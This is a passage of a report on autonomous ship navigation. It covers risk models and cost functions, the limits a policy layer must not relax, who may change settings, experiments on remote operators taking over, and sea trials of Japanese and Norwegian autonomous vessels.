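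The analysts start with STPA, a hazard analysis method, to look for unsafe commands. They then turn the results into a Bayesian network, a set of linked variables with a table of probabilities for each link. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025) describes these networks as widely used to model how risk factors at sea depend on each other. When a sensor reading arrives, the computer updates the probabilities of all the variables connected to it.

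A small example with invented figures shows how this works. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that the ship's radar is degraded. A degraded radar disagrees with other ships' radio identification signals 60 percent of the time, and a healthy one 3 percent of the time. If the two disagree now, the chance that the radar is degraded is:

(0.02 × 0.60) / (0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.03) = 0.29

Suppose a degraded radar misses 5 percent of vessels and a healthy one misses 0.1 percent. As the radar becomes more likely to be degraded, the chance of missing the next vessel rises from 0.2 to 1.5 percent. The policy layer can then slow the ship, even though no alarm has reported a fault.

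Johansen and Utne (2022), in *Supervisory Risk Control of Autonomous Surface Ships*, connected a network of this kind to a controller that weighs risk against operating cost. The controller could change which machinery was running, the ship's control mode and its speed. In their case study, it chose the combination the model rated best for maintaining safe control along a route as conditions changed. That rating depended on the probabilities and costs they had put into the model.

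A year later, Johansen, Blindheim and colleagues (2023), in *Development and testing of a risk-based control system for autonomous ships*, added electronic charts and checked the controller with the combination of temporal logic and Gaussian processes that their co-author Torben had used to test collision avoidance. On two coastal routes, the ship's speed and manoeuvring were similar to those of a crewed ship. This is reassuring, since a risk model with badly wrong weights would probably have produced odd behaviour, but it doesn't rule out a much higher accident rate than a crewed ship's.

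### Risk as a cost or a limit

*Risk-informed control systems for improved operational performance and decision-making* (2021) distinguishes four uses of a risk model: it can make decisions directly, supply costs to an optimiser, set limits for another controller, or add information to a map.

Blindheim and colleagues chose costs, and did without a Bayesian network. They drew three requirements from their hazard analysis and scored each from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the scores gives a priority:

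| Requirement | Severity | Likelihood | Difficulty of detection | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a minimum distance from shallow water | 9 | 4 | 3 | 108 |
| Keep an extra margin in case propulsion fails | 2 | 5 | 3 | 30 |
| Allow for wind blowing towards the shallows | 9 | 6 | 4 | 216 |

Each requirement then becomes a cost of the form

cost = μ × e^(−ζs)

where s is how far the ship is inside the requirement, and μ and ζ are larger for higher priorities. If ζ is 0.01 per metre, every extra 69 metres halves the cost, so a reef close by matters far more than a large island several miles off. The planner adds these costs to those of fuel, steering and leaving the planned path, and looks for the cheapest track over the next 20 minutes.

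In the simulation near Giske, the planned path crossed the edge of the shallows, but the ship went around them. Each calculation took less than a second on a desktop computer, but the simulation included no other vessels, currents or sensor errors. The priorities served only as starting values, and Blindheim and colleagues adjusted the costs by hand until the tracks looked right. They write that there is no conclusive way to verify that such costs satisfy the safety requirements in every scenario.

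The planner in *Risk-Informed Path Planning*, which rejects any track where the risk exceeds a limit, also counts risk as a cost. At each point, its Bayesian network gives the probability of each level of severity for a collision and for a grounding. Severity has a weight of 0 for negligible, 4 for marginal, 16 for moderate, 64 for critical and 256 for catastrophic. The average weight, divided by 256, gives a score r for each hazard, and the planner combines the two scores:

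risk index = 1 − (1 − r for collision) × (1 − r for grounding)

Scores of 0.08 and 0.05 give an index of 0.126, which is below the limit of 0.15. If the collision score rises to 0.11, the index becomes 0.155 and the planner rejects the track.

The test case was a simulated entry to the harbour of Kristiansund at 3 metres per second, with a new plan due every 16.7 seconds. One risk calculation took about 0.19 milliseconds, which leaves time for about 88,000 per plan. The route changed between plans as another vessel moved through the area, so the method is fast enough to keep up with traffic at that speed.

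The meaning of the 0.15 limit is much less clear. The developers chose the network's weights themselves, did not calibrate it against accident data, and use its output only to compare one place with another. They did not intend the limit to accept a 15 percent chance of a catastrophe, which includes loss of life, at a single point on the route, although that is its literal meaning. The output can guide a planner if it ranks tracks correctly, but an administration can't use it to set an acceptance limit until somebody has calibrated it against real frequencies. The planner also ignores the COLREGs and may pass a vessel on the forbidden side if the estimated risk there is low, so it would need to work under a layer that enforces them.

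Several things are hard to include in any risk model. Ji, Zhang and Yang (2026) write in *Research on an energy field model for navigation risk assessment* that uncertainty about how several ships will react to one another significantly limits both risk identification and switching between operating modes. The Kristiansund planner simplifies the problem by considering only the vessel due to pass closest. According to *Integrating Software FMEA and STPA* (2023), traditional risk models concentrate on hardware failures and often overlook software failures. A network with that gap would give a low risk estimate while the navigation program was making a mistake. *Development of risk indicators for losing navigational control of autonomous ships* (2022) found only general indicators, none designed for a particular autonomous vessel, so a developer cannot simply reuse another ship's tables.

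### Slowing down in fog

A choice by expected cost can be very sensitive to the risk estimate. Suppose the container ship is in fog and its policy layer has to choose between 12 and 6 knots. A collision would cost $50 million, and each hour at the lower speed costs $300 in delay. Multiplying the hourly risk of collision by its cost gives these figures:

| | 12 knots | 6 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Collision risk per hour | 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 1,000,000 |
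| Expected collision cost per hour | $500 | $100 |
| Delay per hour | $0 | $300 |
| Total per hour | $500 | $400 |
| Total if both risks are half as large | $250 | $350 |

The ship slows down with the first estimate and keeps its speed with the second. The choice changes when both risks are 75 percent of their original values, since 0.75 × 500 = 0.75 × 100 + 300, so the ship will go through fog at full speed if the risks are underestimated by just over a quarter.

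Nobody can measure the risk that precisely. By the zero-failure formula, showing with 95 percent confidence that the collision rate at 12 knots in fog is below 1 in 100,000 per hour would take about 300,000 hours in fog without a collision, or 34 years of continuous operation. Telling that rate apart from one a quarter lower would take far longer. Simulation can supply more hours, but they are useful only if it models traffic and sensor errors accurately.

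The comparison also assumes that the fog lasts equally long at either speed. If the fog instead covers a 12-mile stretch, the ship spends one hour in it at 12 knots and two hours at 6, and the total costs become $500 and $800. With the original risks, keeping speed now costs less, although slowing down still cuts the chance of a collision from 10 to 4 in a million. Two engineers could therefore program opposite choices without either making an arithmetic error.

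The errors are also likely to be in the dangerous direction, making the vessel less cautious when its sensors get worse. If heavy rain hides small boats from the radar, the policy layer counts fewer vessels, estimates a lower risk and is less likely to slow the vessel down. A separate measure of sensor quality, such as how often the radar and the radio signals disagree, can counteract this only for faults that the designers anticipated.

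Rule 6 of the COLREGs requires a safe speed whatever the delay costs. A better design would first calculate the highest speed at which the ship can still avoid anything it can detect, then let the policy layer choose the cheapest speed below that limit. The risk estimate would still affect the owner's costs, but an error in it could not take the ship above the limit.

### What the layer must never relax

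The same reasoning applies to other limits. However low the estimated risk, a policy layer should not be able to:

- suspend a duty under the COLREGs, such as keeping a lookout or giving way
- take the ship outside its approved operational envelope
- reduce the clearance from the seabed or other vessels below a fixed minimum
- raise its own limit on acceptable risk
- switch off a runtime guard, the operator's override or the logs
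- leave the ship without a fallback state that it can reach

Blindheim and colleagues argue against absolute limits in the planner. They gave every requirement a penalty instead of a fixed limit, so the planner can exceed any of them and always has a solution. This also lets a ship run aground on purpose if the alternative is worse, such as sinking or a large oil spill. A human master might do the same, so the argument has some force. But the planner will also exceed a limit when somebody has set the penalty wrong. It seems safer to make the limits absolute for the policy layer and have the ship enter a fallback state when no permitted option remains. Deliberate grounding, if allowed, can be a contingency plan with its own approval.

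### Who may change the settings

Somebody has to choose the thresholds, costs and probabilities. In the design by Blindheim and colleagues, operators ashore set the highest risk that the ship may accept. This keeps a person responsible for the most important number, but an operator with a late ship has a reason to raise it. The MASS Code does not assign these settings to particular people. A workable division might look like this:

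| Setting | Who may change it | Approval and record |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, safety distance and machinery mode within approved ranges | The policy layer | No approval; automatic log entry |
| A stricter risk limit for one voyage | The master or a remote operator | Takes effect at once; log entry with name and reason |
| A return to the normal risk limit | The master | Confirmation by a second person; log entry |
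| Approved ranges, thresholds, costs and probability tables | The owner, through the developer | New tests and the administration's agreement before installation |
| The limits that the layer must never relax | Nobody during a voyage | Changes only through a new approval of the ship |

This scheme makes it easier to tighten a limit than to relax it, which is usually right. But a stricter setting can also do harm. A larger passing distance could push the container ship towards the sandbank, and a sudden cut in speed could leave it across the cargo vessel's track. Stricter settings therefore also have to come from a tested range.

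The probability tables are the easiest part to overlook, because a developer can revise them without changing the program. In the fog example, changing the numbers by just over a quarter doubles the ship's speed. An administration should therefore treat a new table like a new version of the software and give it a version number, even if someone might argue, as with a retrained controller, that the change is not a major modification under the MASS Code.

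A useful log entry would contain the sensor readings, the estimated risk and cost of every option the layer considered, the option it chose, and the versions of the program and tables. An investigator could then find out whether a ship kept its speed because the estimated risk was low or because the estimated cost of delay was high. The planner in *Risk-Informed Path Planning* already stores part of this. It keeps the network's full output for each point it explores, including points it rejected, so an engineer can see whether collision or grounding made a route unacceptable. The Code's minimum storage period of 30 days gives most accident investigators enough time to secure the data, but checking a risk estimate against experience would require years of records.

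### More settings to test

Every setting the policy layer can select is another version of the ship's behaviour. Four speeds, three safety distances, three machinery modes and two controllers give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 combinations. If 100 computers need ten hours to simulate 30,000 encounters for each combination, they can test all 72 in 30 days.

Changes between combinations are a much bigger problem. Tests of single settings would miss the effects of a cut in speed halfway through a turn planned for 12 knots. There are 5,112 possible changes (72 × 71), and running 30,000 encounters for each would occupy the same computers for almost six years.

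Designers can reduce this number considerably by making every change pass through one cautious default setting. Only 142 changes then remain, and testing them takes about two months. Eriksen and colleagues' rule that every change of state goes through "safe" has the same advantage. The response is slower, however, for example when a give-way situation suddenly becomes an emergency. Designers can also forbid changes of speed during an avoiding manoeuvre unless a collision is imminent, and require a setting to stay in force for several minutes. This also prevents the ship from alternating between 12 and 6 knots when the estimated risk hovers around the switching point, which would confuse other vessels.

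A simpler policy layer may achieve most of what a risk model does. A table that sets a maximum speed for each of three bands of visibility needs no Bayesian network, and a surveyor can check every row. However, the table cannot combine small warning signs, such as slightly poor visibility, a doubtful radar and an onshore wind, that would not individually justify slowing down. A risk model can, and an owner can get much of its benefit with little danger by allowing it only to lower the speed that the table permits. If the model is wrong, the ship may arrive late or slow down at an awkward moment, but it will not go faster than the surveyor agreed.

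## Experiments on human supervision and override

If the navigation software misjudges a situation, an operator ashore may be able to correct it, but only by noticing the mistake, working out what to do and getting a command to the ship while there is still room to manoeuvre. An override adds safety only if operators can usually do all of this, and if they can't, its main effect is that an operator can be blamed when something goes wrong.

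The University of York's *Boundaries Of AUTonomy (BOAUT)* project studied remote operations centres. Its summary reports that operators ashore can detect and diagnose a vessel's dangerous departures from its plan in time to act. But trials with maritime practitioners raised the concern that operators could be unfairly blamed when automation breaks down, even though they have no meaningful influence on the situation.

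If an operator gets an alarm 40 seconds before a collision, but the ship needs 90 seconds to turn clear, the log will still show that a responsible person was warned before the collision. An investigator should ask whether a competent operator who did everything right could have changed the outcome, and designers can ask the same question before the ship sails.

### Four minutes to act

Two ships approaching head-on, each at 15 knots, close at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile a minute. At three nautical miles apart, they are six minutes from a collision. If the turn has to start when they are one nautical mile apart, four minutes remain for the software to raise an alert and for the operator to understand the scene, decide and send a command.

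Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), in *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, asked 47 master mariners how long they need when a junior officer calls them to the bridge. This is rather like taking over an autonomous ship, since the ship runs without the master until something goes wrong. For an emergency, the masters' answers averaged 2.9 minutes to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions. That would leave 66 seconds for everything else in the head-on meeting. Nine masters said five minutes, by which time the ships would be half a mile apart. The longest answer was ten minutes.

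The distance at which the software has to raise the alert therefore depends on how slow an operator the designers allow for. If deciding and sending the command takes one more minute, the distances are:

| Time the operator needs to understand the situation | Distance at which the alert must go out |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 2 miles |
| 3 minutes | 3 miles |
| 5 minutes | 4 miles |
| 10 minutes | 6.5 miles |

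The last distance is more than the six miles at which a large ship's masthead lights must be visible, so a camera might not have detected the other ship yet.

These estimates come from memory, and they include the walk to the bridge, which an operator already at a console would not have to make. But a master who reaches the bridge finds an officer who can explain what is happening, while the operator of an uncrewed ship would have only the equipment. When 37 of the masters recalled their most stressful call, 27 rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 said the same of the alarms and messages from the bridge equipment.

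Research on cars is a poor guide to these times because a driver is already at the wheel and can look at the road, while a remote operator may have spent the last hour watching a different ship in different weather. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of experiments with drivers, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, with means in individual studies from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

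In the night crossing, the radar fails about three and a half minutes before the link does. An operator who was alerted immediately and needed 2.9 minutes to understand the situation would barely have time to send one command before losing contact. If the software waited for clear evidence that the other vessel was a danger, the alert would probably come too late.

### An experiment with simulated ferries

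Veitch, Alsos and colleagues (2024), in *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, tested how well people take control from ashore. Their 32 participants were navigators and gamers, and each of them made two interventions in a simulator. In one, the software detected a critical event and handed over control. In the other, the participant had to detect the event and take control. The experimenters varied five conditions:

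- whether the participant was a navigator or a gamer
- 5 or 30 minutes of passive monitoring before the event
- one or three vessels to supervise
- 20 or 60 seconds in which to act
- with or without a decision support system

Participants did worse with three vessels, with less time and without decision support. A longer wait affected their boredom but had only minor effects on their performance.

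*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) analysed the collision data from this work in more detail. The simulated vessel was a copy of *milliAmpere2*, an 8.4-metre passenger ferry built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. The ferry stopped by itself to let one boat pass, which left it in the path of another. The software could deal with only one boat on a collision course, so the operator had to take over. In some runs, an on-screen warning prompted the operator to do so.

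This table shows how often the operator took over before a collision:

| Time available | Ferries to supervise | With a warning | Without a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | One or three | 100% | 100% |
| 20 seconds | One | 100% | 75% |
| 20 seconds | Three | 75% | 0% |

An operator who pressed the button one second before the crash would count as having been in time, so the results for 60 seconds are less reassuring than they look. Cheng and colleagues also checked whether both boats were still more than 15.4 metres away when the operator pressed the button. That distance is the combined length of the ferry and one boat, and a boat doing 5 knots covers it in six seconds. They estimated from a statistical model of the data that operators with 60 seconds managed this 69 percent of the time, and operators with 20 seconds only 20 percent.

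Operators also had trouble after taking control. Ten runs ended in a collision before the takeover and three after it. In the model, only 12 percent of manual manoeuvres are adequate for an even mix of conditions. The standard was strict, since the ferry had to stay more than 15.4 metres from both boats and the operator had to report having followed a plan. Even so, a risk assessment that counts every prompt takeover as a success would be much too optimistic.

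The 32 participants made two interventions each, so each combination of time, ferries and warning had at most eight runs on average. Even if all 32 interventions at 60 seconds had succeeded, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 9 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The experiment is good evidence that time matters a great deal, but its percentages are not a sound basis for a different vessel's safety case. Its times don't apply to large ships either, because a large container ship can need two or three minutes just to turn through 90 degrees.

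Results from such experiments can be fragile. A 2023 preprint by Veitch, Alsos and Cheng reported that gamers did better than navigators in some conditions, but in the published version, which has the same title, neither group did better. This doesn't show that remote operators can do without experience at sea, because steering a small ferry away from two boats uses little of a navigator's knowledge. A test in which participants had to work out who gives way among several ships in fog might well show a difference between the groups.

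### Boredom and misplaced trust

Boredom made surprisingly little difference, given the widely accepted view that people are poor at supervising equipment that rarely needs them. Some results were even better after the longer wait. Among participants who had 20 seconds and took over before a collision, half of those who had waited 30 minutes then kept clear of both boats, compared with none of those who had waited five minutes. With so few runs, this difference is probably due to chance.

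The thirty-minute session was also much shorter than a navigator's watch, which often lasts four hours. A remote operator might go for weeks without an emergency, whereas every participant faced one within the session and may well have expected it. The experimenters required participants to keep watching the screens and made sure they could see and hear the takeover request, so the experiment couldn't include operators who had fallen asleep, left the room or silenced an alarm. Participants also knew that nobody was in danger. Real danger might make some operators more attentive and make others freeze, and a simulator can't show which reaction is more common.

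If alert people who expect trouble fail at a task in a simulator, operators at work will probably fail at it too. Success in the simulator is much weaker evidence that operators will manage it at four in the morning after an uneventful month. Owners could collect some of the missing data on real watches by running unannounced drills and timing the responses. Cheng and colleagues suggest giving operators suitable activities to keep them alert, though too absorbing an activity would presumably slow them down.

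Operators who trust the software too much stop checking it, and those who trust it too little take control unnecessarily. In simulators, seafarers have struggled to recognise and diagnose faults in automated systems. *Foundation models on the bridge* cites a simulator study in which people trusted an automated voice on the ship's radio less than they trusted a human officer. Low trust can be appropriate, because the right amount depends on how well the software performs in the situation.

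Trusting the software too much is most dangerous when it fails to detect its own mistake. If a fishing vessel's skipper never set the signal to show that it was fishing, the operator's display could show a container ship as the stand-on vessel, which should hold its course, and no alarm would sound. The operator would have to notice the nets in the camera image to catch the mistake. *Foundation models on the bridge* describes a prototype control room that puts the camera view first and shows clearly which mode the ship is in and who has control. This should make such mistakes easier to see if the operator is still looking, but many operators won't be looking if the software has been right in the last 5,000 encounters.

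### How many ships one person can watch

Man and Persson, who study the remote operation of electric ferries, note that operators may have to supervise several vessels at once. Much of the saving from remote operation depends on this, because using a separate operator for every ship moves part of the crew ashore without reducing it much.

The ferry experiment does not establish how many ferries one person can safely supervise. It tested only two cases, one ferry and three, and the participants with three ferries also had heavier traffic to monitor, with 15 boats in the canal instead of fewer than ten. The results therefore don't show how much of the difficulty came from the extra ferries and how much from the extra boats.

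To estimate roughly how the problem grows, suppose each ship needs help once a day on average, at random times, and each request keeps the operator busy for 15 minutes.

| Ships per operator | Requests per year | Requests during which another ship also needs help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 365 | 0 |
| 3 | 1,095 | 23 |
| 10 | 3,650 | 327 |

With ten ships instead of three, the operator has just over three times as many requests but more than fourteen times as many clashes. The true number of clashes would probably be higher, because requests don't arrive independently. Fog can cover a whole strait, and a faulty update can disrupt the software on every ship at once.

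The number of ships an operator supervises matters less if each ship can wait safely for an answer. An operator with ten ships can deal with two requests in turn if every ship can hold a safe position for half an hour. If the ships need an answer within four minutes, even three may be too many unless a colleague is free to help. An administration that approves a ratio of ships to operators should therefore ask how long each ship can manage without an answer, both in ordinary conditions and on the worst day of the year.

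### What happens to human control when the link fails

People can control an autonomous ship in several ways, and these depend on the link to very different degrees:

| Form of control | Example | If the link fails | If the link is slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before action | The ship turns only after the operator agrees | The ship cannot act, unless it has permission to continue alone | Every decision waits for a message in each direction |
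| Supervision with veto | The software announces a turn and makes it after 30 seconds unless the operator objects | Nobody can object | An objection may arrive halfway through the turn |
| Override on request | The software asks the operator to take over | Nobody can take over | Single commands still work, but steering by joystick becomes difficult |
| Limits set before the voyage | The master bars the ship from a strait after dark | The limits still apply | The limits still apply |

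Human approval suits slow decisions, such as a new voyage plan. In the head-on meeting, waiting for approval would take most of the four minutes, even when the software had chosen the right turn.

Supervision with a veto adds no delay when the operator agrees, but the software has to interpret the operator's silence. An operator who does not respond may agree with the planned turn, be looking at another ship or have lost the connection. Regular test messages can confirm that the link works, but not that the operator is paying attention. If the software always treats silence as consent, the ship becomes fully autonomous whenever its operator is distracted.

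Some override commands need a better communication link than others. *Human-centred risk assessment for a land-based control interface for an autonomous vessel* describes a control pad for the ferry *milliAmpere2* with commands to stop and hold position, to drop the anchor and to switch to manual control. After one short message, the ferry can hold position on its own. Manual control needs a steady flow of video to shore and commands back. At a closing speed of 30 knots, two ships come 154 metres closer during a ten-second delay, so an operator steering with a joystick would be relying on outdated video.

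The York project suggests another option, in which the operator supports the software's reasoning without taking full control of the ship. In the fishing example, the operator could mark the other vessel as fishing and let the software give way to it. This needs only one message and leaves the steering to a system that already has the ship's position and speed, although the operator can still mislabel the vessel.

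A ship can use different forms of control for different functions. Frizell and Weir (2024), in *Perils of the Human Operator in Maritime Autonomous Systems*, stress the importance of deciding which functions go to people and which to machines. The master might set limits before departure and approve route changes, while the operator can override the system if something unexpected happens. Once the link is down in the night crossing, only the limits still apply, and they cover only what somebody foresaw. A minimum distance from the sandbank would help, but a person who set limits in port could not have known that a cargo vessel would be crossing just as a radar failed.

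### When the override causes the accident

An operator can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. Suppose that a ship has 100,000 encounters, and that the operator corrects half of the cases in which the software would have failed. With invented figures for how often the operator spoils a sound manoeuvre, the totals are:

| Software failures without an operator | Sound manoeuvres that the operator spoils | Failures corrected | Failures caused | Total failures |
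|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 150 |
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 5 | 10 | 15 |

The same operator makes the ship safer in the second row but more dangerous in the third, because the improved software leaves fewer mistakes to correct. An owner who upgrades the software may therefore also have to make overrides rarer, for example by asking operators to confirm a command that departs from a manoeuvre already under way.

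According to *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships*, researchers had made great advances in algorithms and sensors but had rarely examined the operators' tasks and how they fail. Cheng and colleagues list operator errors from earlier analyses, including misreading information, sending a command too late, sending the wrong command and sending a command to the wrong ship. An operator with three similar ferries on three similar screens could easily send a command to the wrong one. Timing can also make a reasonable command harmful. For example, the container ship may have already started to turn behind the cargo vessel when an operator who has just arrived sees the sandbank ahead. If the operator turns the ship back to port, it may end up across the cargo vessel's bow.

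A delayed command is hazardous because the operator chose it for a situation that no longer exists. The ship can check when the operator sent each command and reject any that are more than a few seconds old. It should then notify the operator, who might otherwise think the ship had carried out the command.

The command link is also a way in for attackers. In *Future of Maritime Autonomy*, Palbar Misas, Hopcraft and Tam consider cybersecurity together with trust and the mariner's situational awareness. These are hard to separate at a remote operations centre, because an intruder who can alter the operator's display can endanger the ship without sending any commands. For example, a well-placed false radar echo could mislead the operator into steering the ship aground.

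Security partly conflicts with the simple, immediate override that the Code calls for. A runtime guard that checks the operator's commands would stop an intruder from ramming another ship, but it would also stop a master from deliberately grounding the ship to keep it from sinking. If the operator can switch off the guard, so can an intruder using the operator's account. A reasonable compromise is to let safe commands, such as slowing down in open water, take effect at once, and to require a second authorised person to confirm, from a separate account, any command the guard classifies as dangerous. Confirmation would cause a delay in a real emergency, but deliberate groundings are very rare.

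Testing the ship, the link and the control room separately would miss many of these problems. Liam Talbot argues in IMarEST's *From MASS Code to Maritime Practice* (2026) that looking at each component independently risks missing the interfaces between them.

### Whether a person must always be able to intervene

Ocean Autonomy's *Why meaningful human control matters more as AI and autonomy advance* argues that people matter no less as ships become more autonomous. They intervene less often, but the decisions that reach them are likely to be more complex, urgent and consequential. On this view, engineers have to design for human control because it will not persist by itself as autonomy increases.

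The best reason to keep a person available is that nobody can list every emergency in advance. When Wróbel and colleagues asked masters for the most frequent reasons they were called to the bridge, none mentioned fire. Fire came up only when the researchers asked about the most stressful call. Since experienced masters can leave out fire, a design team may also miss an emergency, even a worse one. There is also a moral argument that a person should answer for decisions that put other people's lives at risk.

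Critics can reply that a vessel which needs rescue within minutes isn't ready to sail alone. The rescue works only if the link is up, the operator is awake and free, the screen shows the right picture and the operator makes a good decision, all within about four minutes. A failing power supply could both cause the emergency and cut the link. And if the main effect of having an operator is that someone takes the blame, the moral argument counts against the arrangement, because a person who could not have prevented the accident should not have to answer for it.

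The critics seem right about emergencies that last minutes, and the defenders of human control about those that last hours. A master should be able to intervene whenever the link works, but a safety assessment should not rely on this in emergencies that develop faster than operators can reliably handle. The slowest master in the survey needed ten minutes, so a dividing line of 10 or 15 minutes would be a sensible starting point until better data exist. An administration could test for this by disconnecting the operator during the simulated encounters and requiring the ship to still meet its collision limit. Under this division, the operator would deal with problems such as a slow leak, a storm on the planned route or a call from the coastguard.

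This standard would keep some ships from sailing without a crew, including ships that would probably do well with a good operator ashore. That is a drawback, but few owners can yet show that their operators are good. Kei writes that developers pay too little attention to how people will supervise autonomous systems and intervene in them, and that training has not kept up with the technology. Until that changes, the owner can keep a crew aboard or choose a route where the ship can safely wait for help. If an owner instead relies on a four-minute rescue and it fails, whoever decided that four minutes was enough should bear most of the responsibility.

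## Sea trials, ships in service and accidents

Unlike any simulator, a voyage tests machinery, software, shore link and people together, among ships whose crews have not agreed to take part. But almost every large autonomous vessel so far has sailed with people aboard who could take over, so its record shows how well the software and crew performed together. Working out how the software would have performed alone requires knowing when and why the crew intervened, which developers rarely publish.

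### The Suzaku in Tokyo Bay

The 95-metre container ship *Suzaku* sailed from Tokyo Bay to Ise Bay and back between 26 February and 1 March 2022, taking about 20 hours each way. The trial was part of MEGURI2040, a programme that the Nippon Foundation, a Japanese charity, launched to relieve a shortage of seafarers and reduce accidents.

The software took the ship off its berth, followed the route and avoided other traffic. A crew stayed aboard and overrode the system "on a few occasions", according to *Captainless Container Ship Navigates Tokyo Bay in World First*. Staff at a support centre ashore monitored the ship, and on 28 February they controlled it by satellite from about 300 kilometres away. The Nippon Foundation's *Targeting 2025 for Fully Autonomous Navigation* (2022) reports temporary gaps in the link, although the developers had combined satellite and mobile connections with automatic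 switching between them.

The foundation reports 97.4 percent autonomous operation on the way out and 99.7 percent on the way back. If these are shares of time, people steered for about 31 minutes on the first leg and less than four minutes on the second. Marine Link's *Autonomous Containership Trialed in Japan* (2022), which quotes the head of the company that supplied the ship's camera system, rounds the result up to 99 percent of 40 hours.

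Satoru Kuwahara, who directed the project, never called the trial a success. He had wanted it to reveal problems, and the gaps in the link were one of them. The trial also provides little statistical evidence. The ship made 107 avoiding manoeuvres on the way out. Even if the software had handled all of them without help, that would support only a failure rate below about 2.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

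### Four certified ships, all with crews

The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026) reports that four MEGURI2040 ships have since passed inspection by Japan's transport ministry (MLIT) as autonomous vessels. The table combines the foundation's dates with equipment details from MLIT's *実証運航船４隻の比較*, a comparison published before the *Genbu* was finished.

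| Ship | Route | Passed inspection | Cameras that feed the software | Who carries out the planned avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olympia Dream Seto*, 65 m ferry | Okayama to Shodoshima island | December 2025 | None; people do this | Software, under human supervision |
| *Genbu*, 135 m container ship | Kobe to Tokyo, with stops | 28 January 2026 | All round | Software |
| *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, 174 m vehicle and cargo ship | Kushiro to Hitachi | 9 February 2026 | All round | Software |
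| *Mikage*, 97 m container ship | Kobe to Nagoya | 25 March 2026 | 180 degrees | Software |

The *Genbu* is the only one of the four designed for autonomy from the start. It can berth and unberth automatically, and engineers can monitor its machinery from shore. The classification society ClassNK certified it on 26 January, and it entered regular service on 30 January, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World's 1st Automated Coastal Container Vessel (MASS) Enters Commercial Service* (2026). Riviera describes the ship's voyages as semi-autonomous, with the crew monitoring the system.

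The Nippon Foundation calls all four ships equivalent to "Level 4", a term borrowed from self-driving cars for a vehicle that can run without human intervention in a designated area under certain conditions. The term is easy to misread as meaning that the ships run without a crew, and the foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) even refers to "fully crewless operations". The same page lists the *Mikage* as still awaiting certification, ten weeks after the foundation announced that the ship had passed.

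Kuwahara, who now directs the whole programme, describes the system more cautiously in *MEGURI2040 Fully Autonomous Ship Program* (2026), published by NYK, the shipping group that leads much of the work. The system can run a ship without people when conditions permit, but its developers did not design it for hands-off operation all year round. People take over when traffic is heavy and the risk of collision is high, or when the system becomes less stable. The aim is to leave the bridge empty while a crew remains on the ship.

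The state inspection has two steps. Inspectors first check the design before anyone installs the equipment. A ship that passes is an "initial-stage autonomous ship", on which people must take part in every task of the navigation system. After the second inspection, it may sail with only its crew aboard, without the developers. The certificate means that ordinary seafarers can run the ship with this system, which is an achievement for new technology but far from permission to sail with nobody aboard.

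MLIT's comparison also shows that the lookout on all four ships still depends on people, who identify other vessels' lights, shapes and light signals and listen for sound signals and radio calls. If a fishing boat had its nets out but its skipper had not set the radio signal, somebody in the *Genbu*'s crew would have to notice its lights or shapes. If this arrangement still applies, somebody has to be on the bridge to look and listen, so leaving it empty remains a future aim.

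The planned crew cuts would still leave people on board. A coastal cargo ship of the *Mikage*'s size normally has six people for navigation, working in pairs over three shifts. NYK describes a plan to replace one person in each pair with software, which would leave three. The chief engineer could move to a support centre ashore.

Three manufacturers each supplied a collision-avoidance program for a Japanese ferry. Baird Maritime's *Autonomous navigation system retrofit completed on Japanese ferry* reports that they compared the programs in trials and used the results to refine them. Three independently written programs are less likely to make the same mistake than three copies of one, so running them side by side could also be a useful check in service. However, the programs may become more alike as the manufacturers learn from each other.

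A certified ship doesn't necessarily sail under software control on every trip. When the ferry entered service, its operator planned to make full use of the autonomous functions only once the crew knew the system better, according to JST, Japan's science and technology agency. By March 2026, all four ships could operate autonomously on their routes, and shore staff had tested supporting several ships at once. NYK expected this stage of the programme to run until September 2026, and MLIT plans to use the ships' data to prepare for full commercial use by about 2030. The foundation's announcements give each ship's route, dates and equipment, but not the number of interventions.

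### The Yara Birkeland's crew

Norway's *Yara Birkeland* is a battery-powered ship that can carry 120 containers. It takes fertiliser from a factory at Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik, 11 nautical miles away, in about an hour. Its owner, the fertiliser company Yara, and its technology supplier, Kongsberg, have revised the timetable several times:

| Date of plan | What the companies expected | What happened |
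|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Service with a crew from late 2018, autonomous operation from 2020 | Commercial service began in spring 2022, with a crew |
| 2021 | Two years of testing, then certification as autonomous | Two years into service, three people were still aboard |
| 2023 | Autonomy within two years | By about 2025, the crew was still three, with a cut to two planned |

Kongsberg published the first of these plans, and Maritime Danmark's *Yara Birkeland sejler fortsat med besætning* reported the last. The crew of the Yara Birkeland has shrunk from five at launch. According to Kongsberg, the technician was to leave next and move ashore. Staff at a control centre in Horten monitor the ship and two others. They can take control remotely and send engineers to fix faults.

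The ship made its first fully autonomous voyage in March 2023, under human supervision. By about spring 2024 it had completed 175 voyages of all kinds, and Yara blamed "regulatory issues" for the need to carry a crew of three. Kongsberg likewise says that the law requires people on the bridge. This explanation is plausible but hard for outsiders to test. If a government wants proof that the ship is safe without a crew before it lets the crew leave, voyages with a crew ready to correct the software will not provide it. Publishing every correction the crew makes would help, and it requires no change in the law.

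The voyages are also very similar. If none of the 175 ended in a collision, the collision rate for this ship with a crew on this route is below 1.7 percent per voyage, at 95 percent confidence. A short fixed route is a sensible place to start because engineers can learn its rocks and ferry traffic in detail. For the same reason, success there is poor evidence of how a ship would perform in unfamiliar waters.

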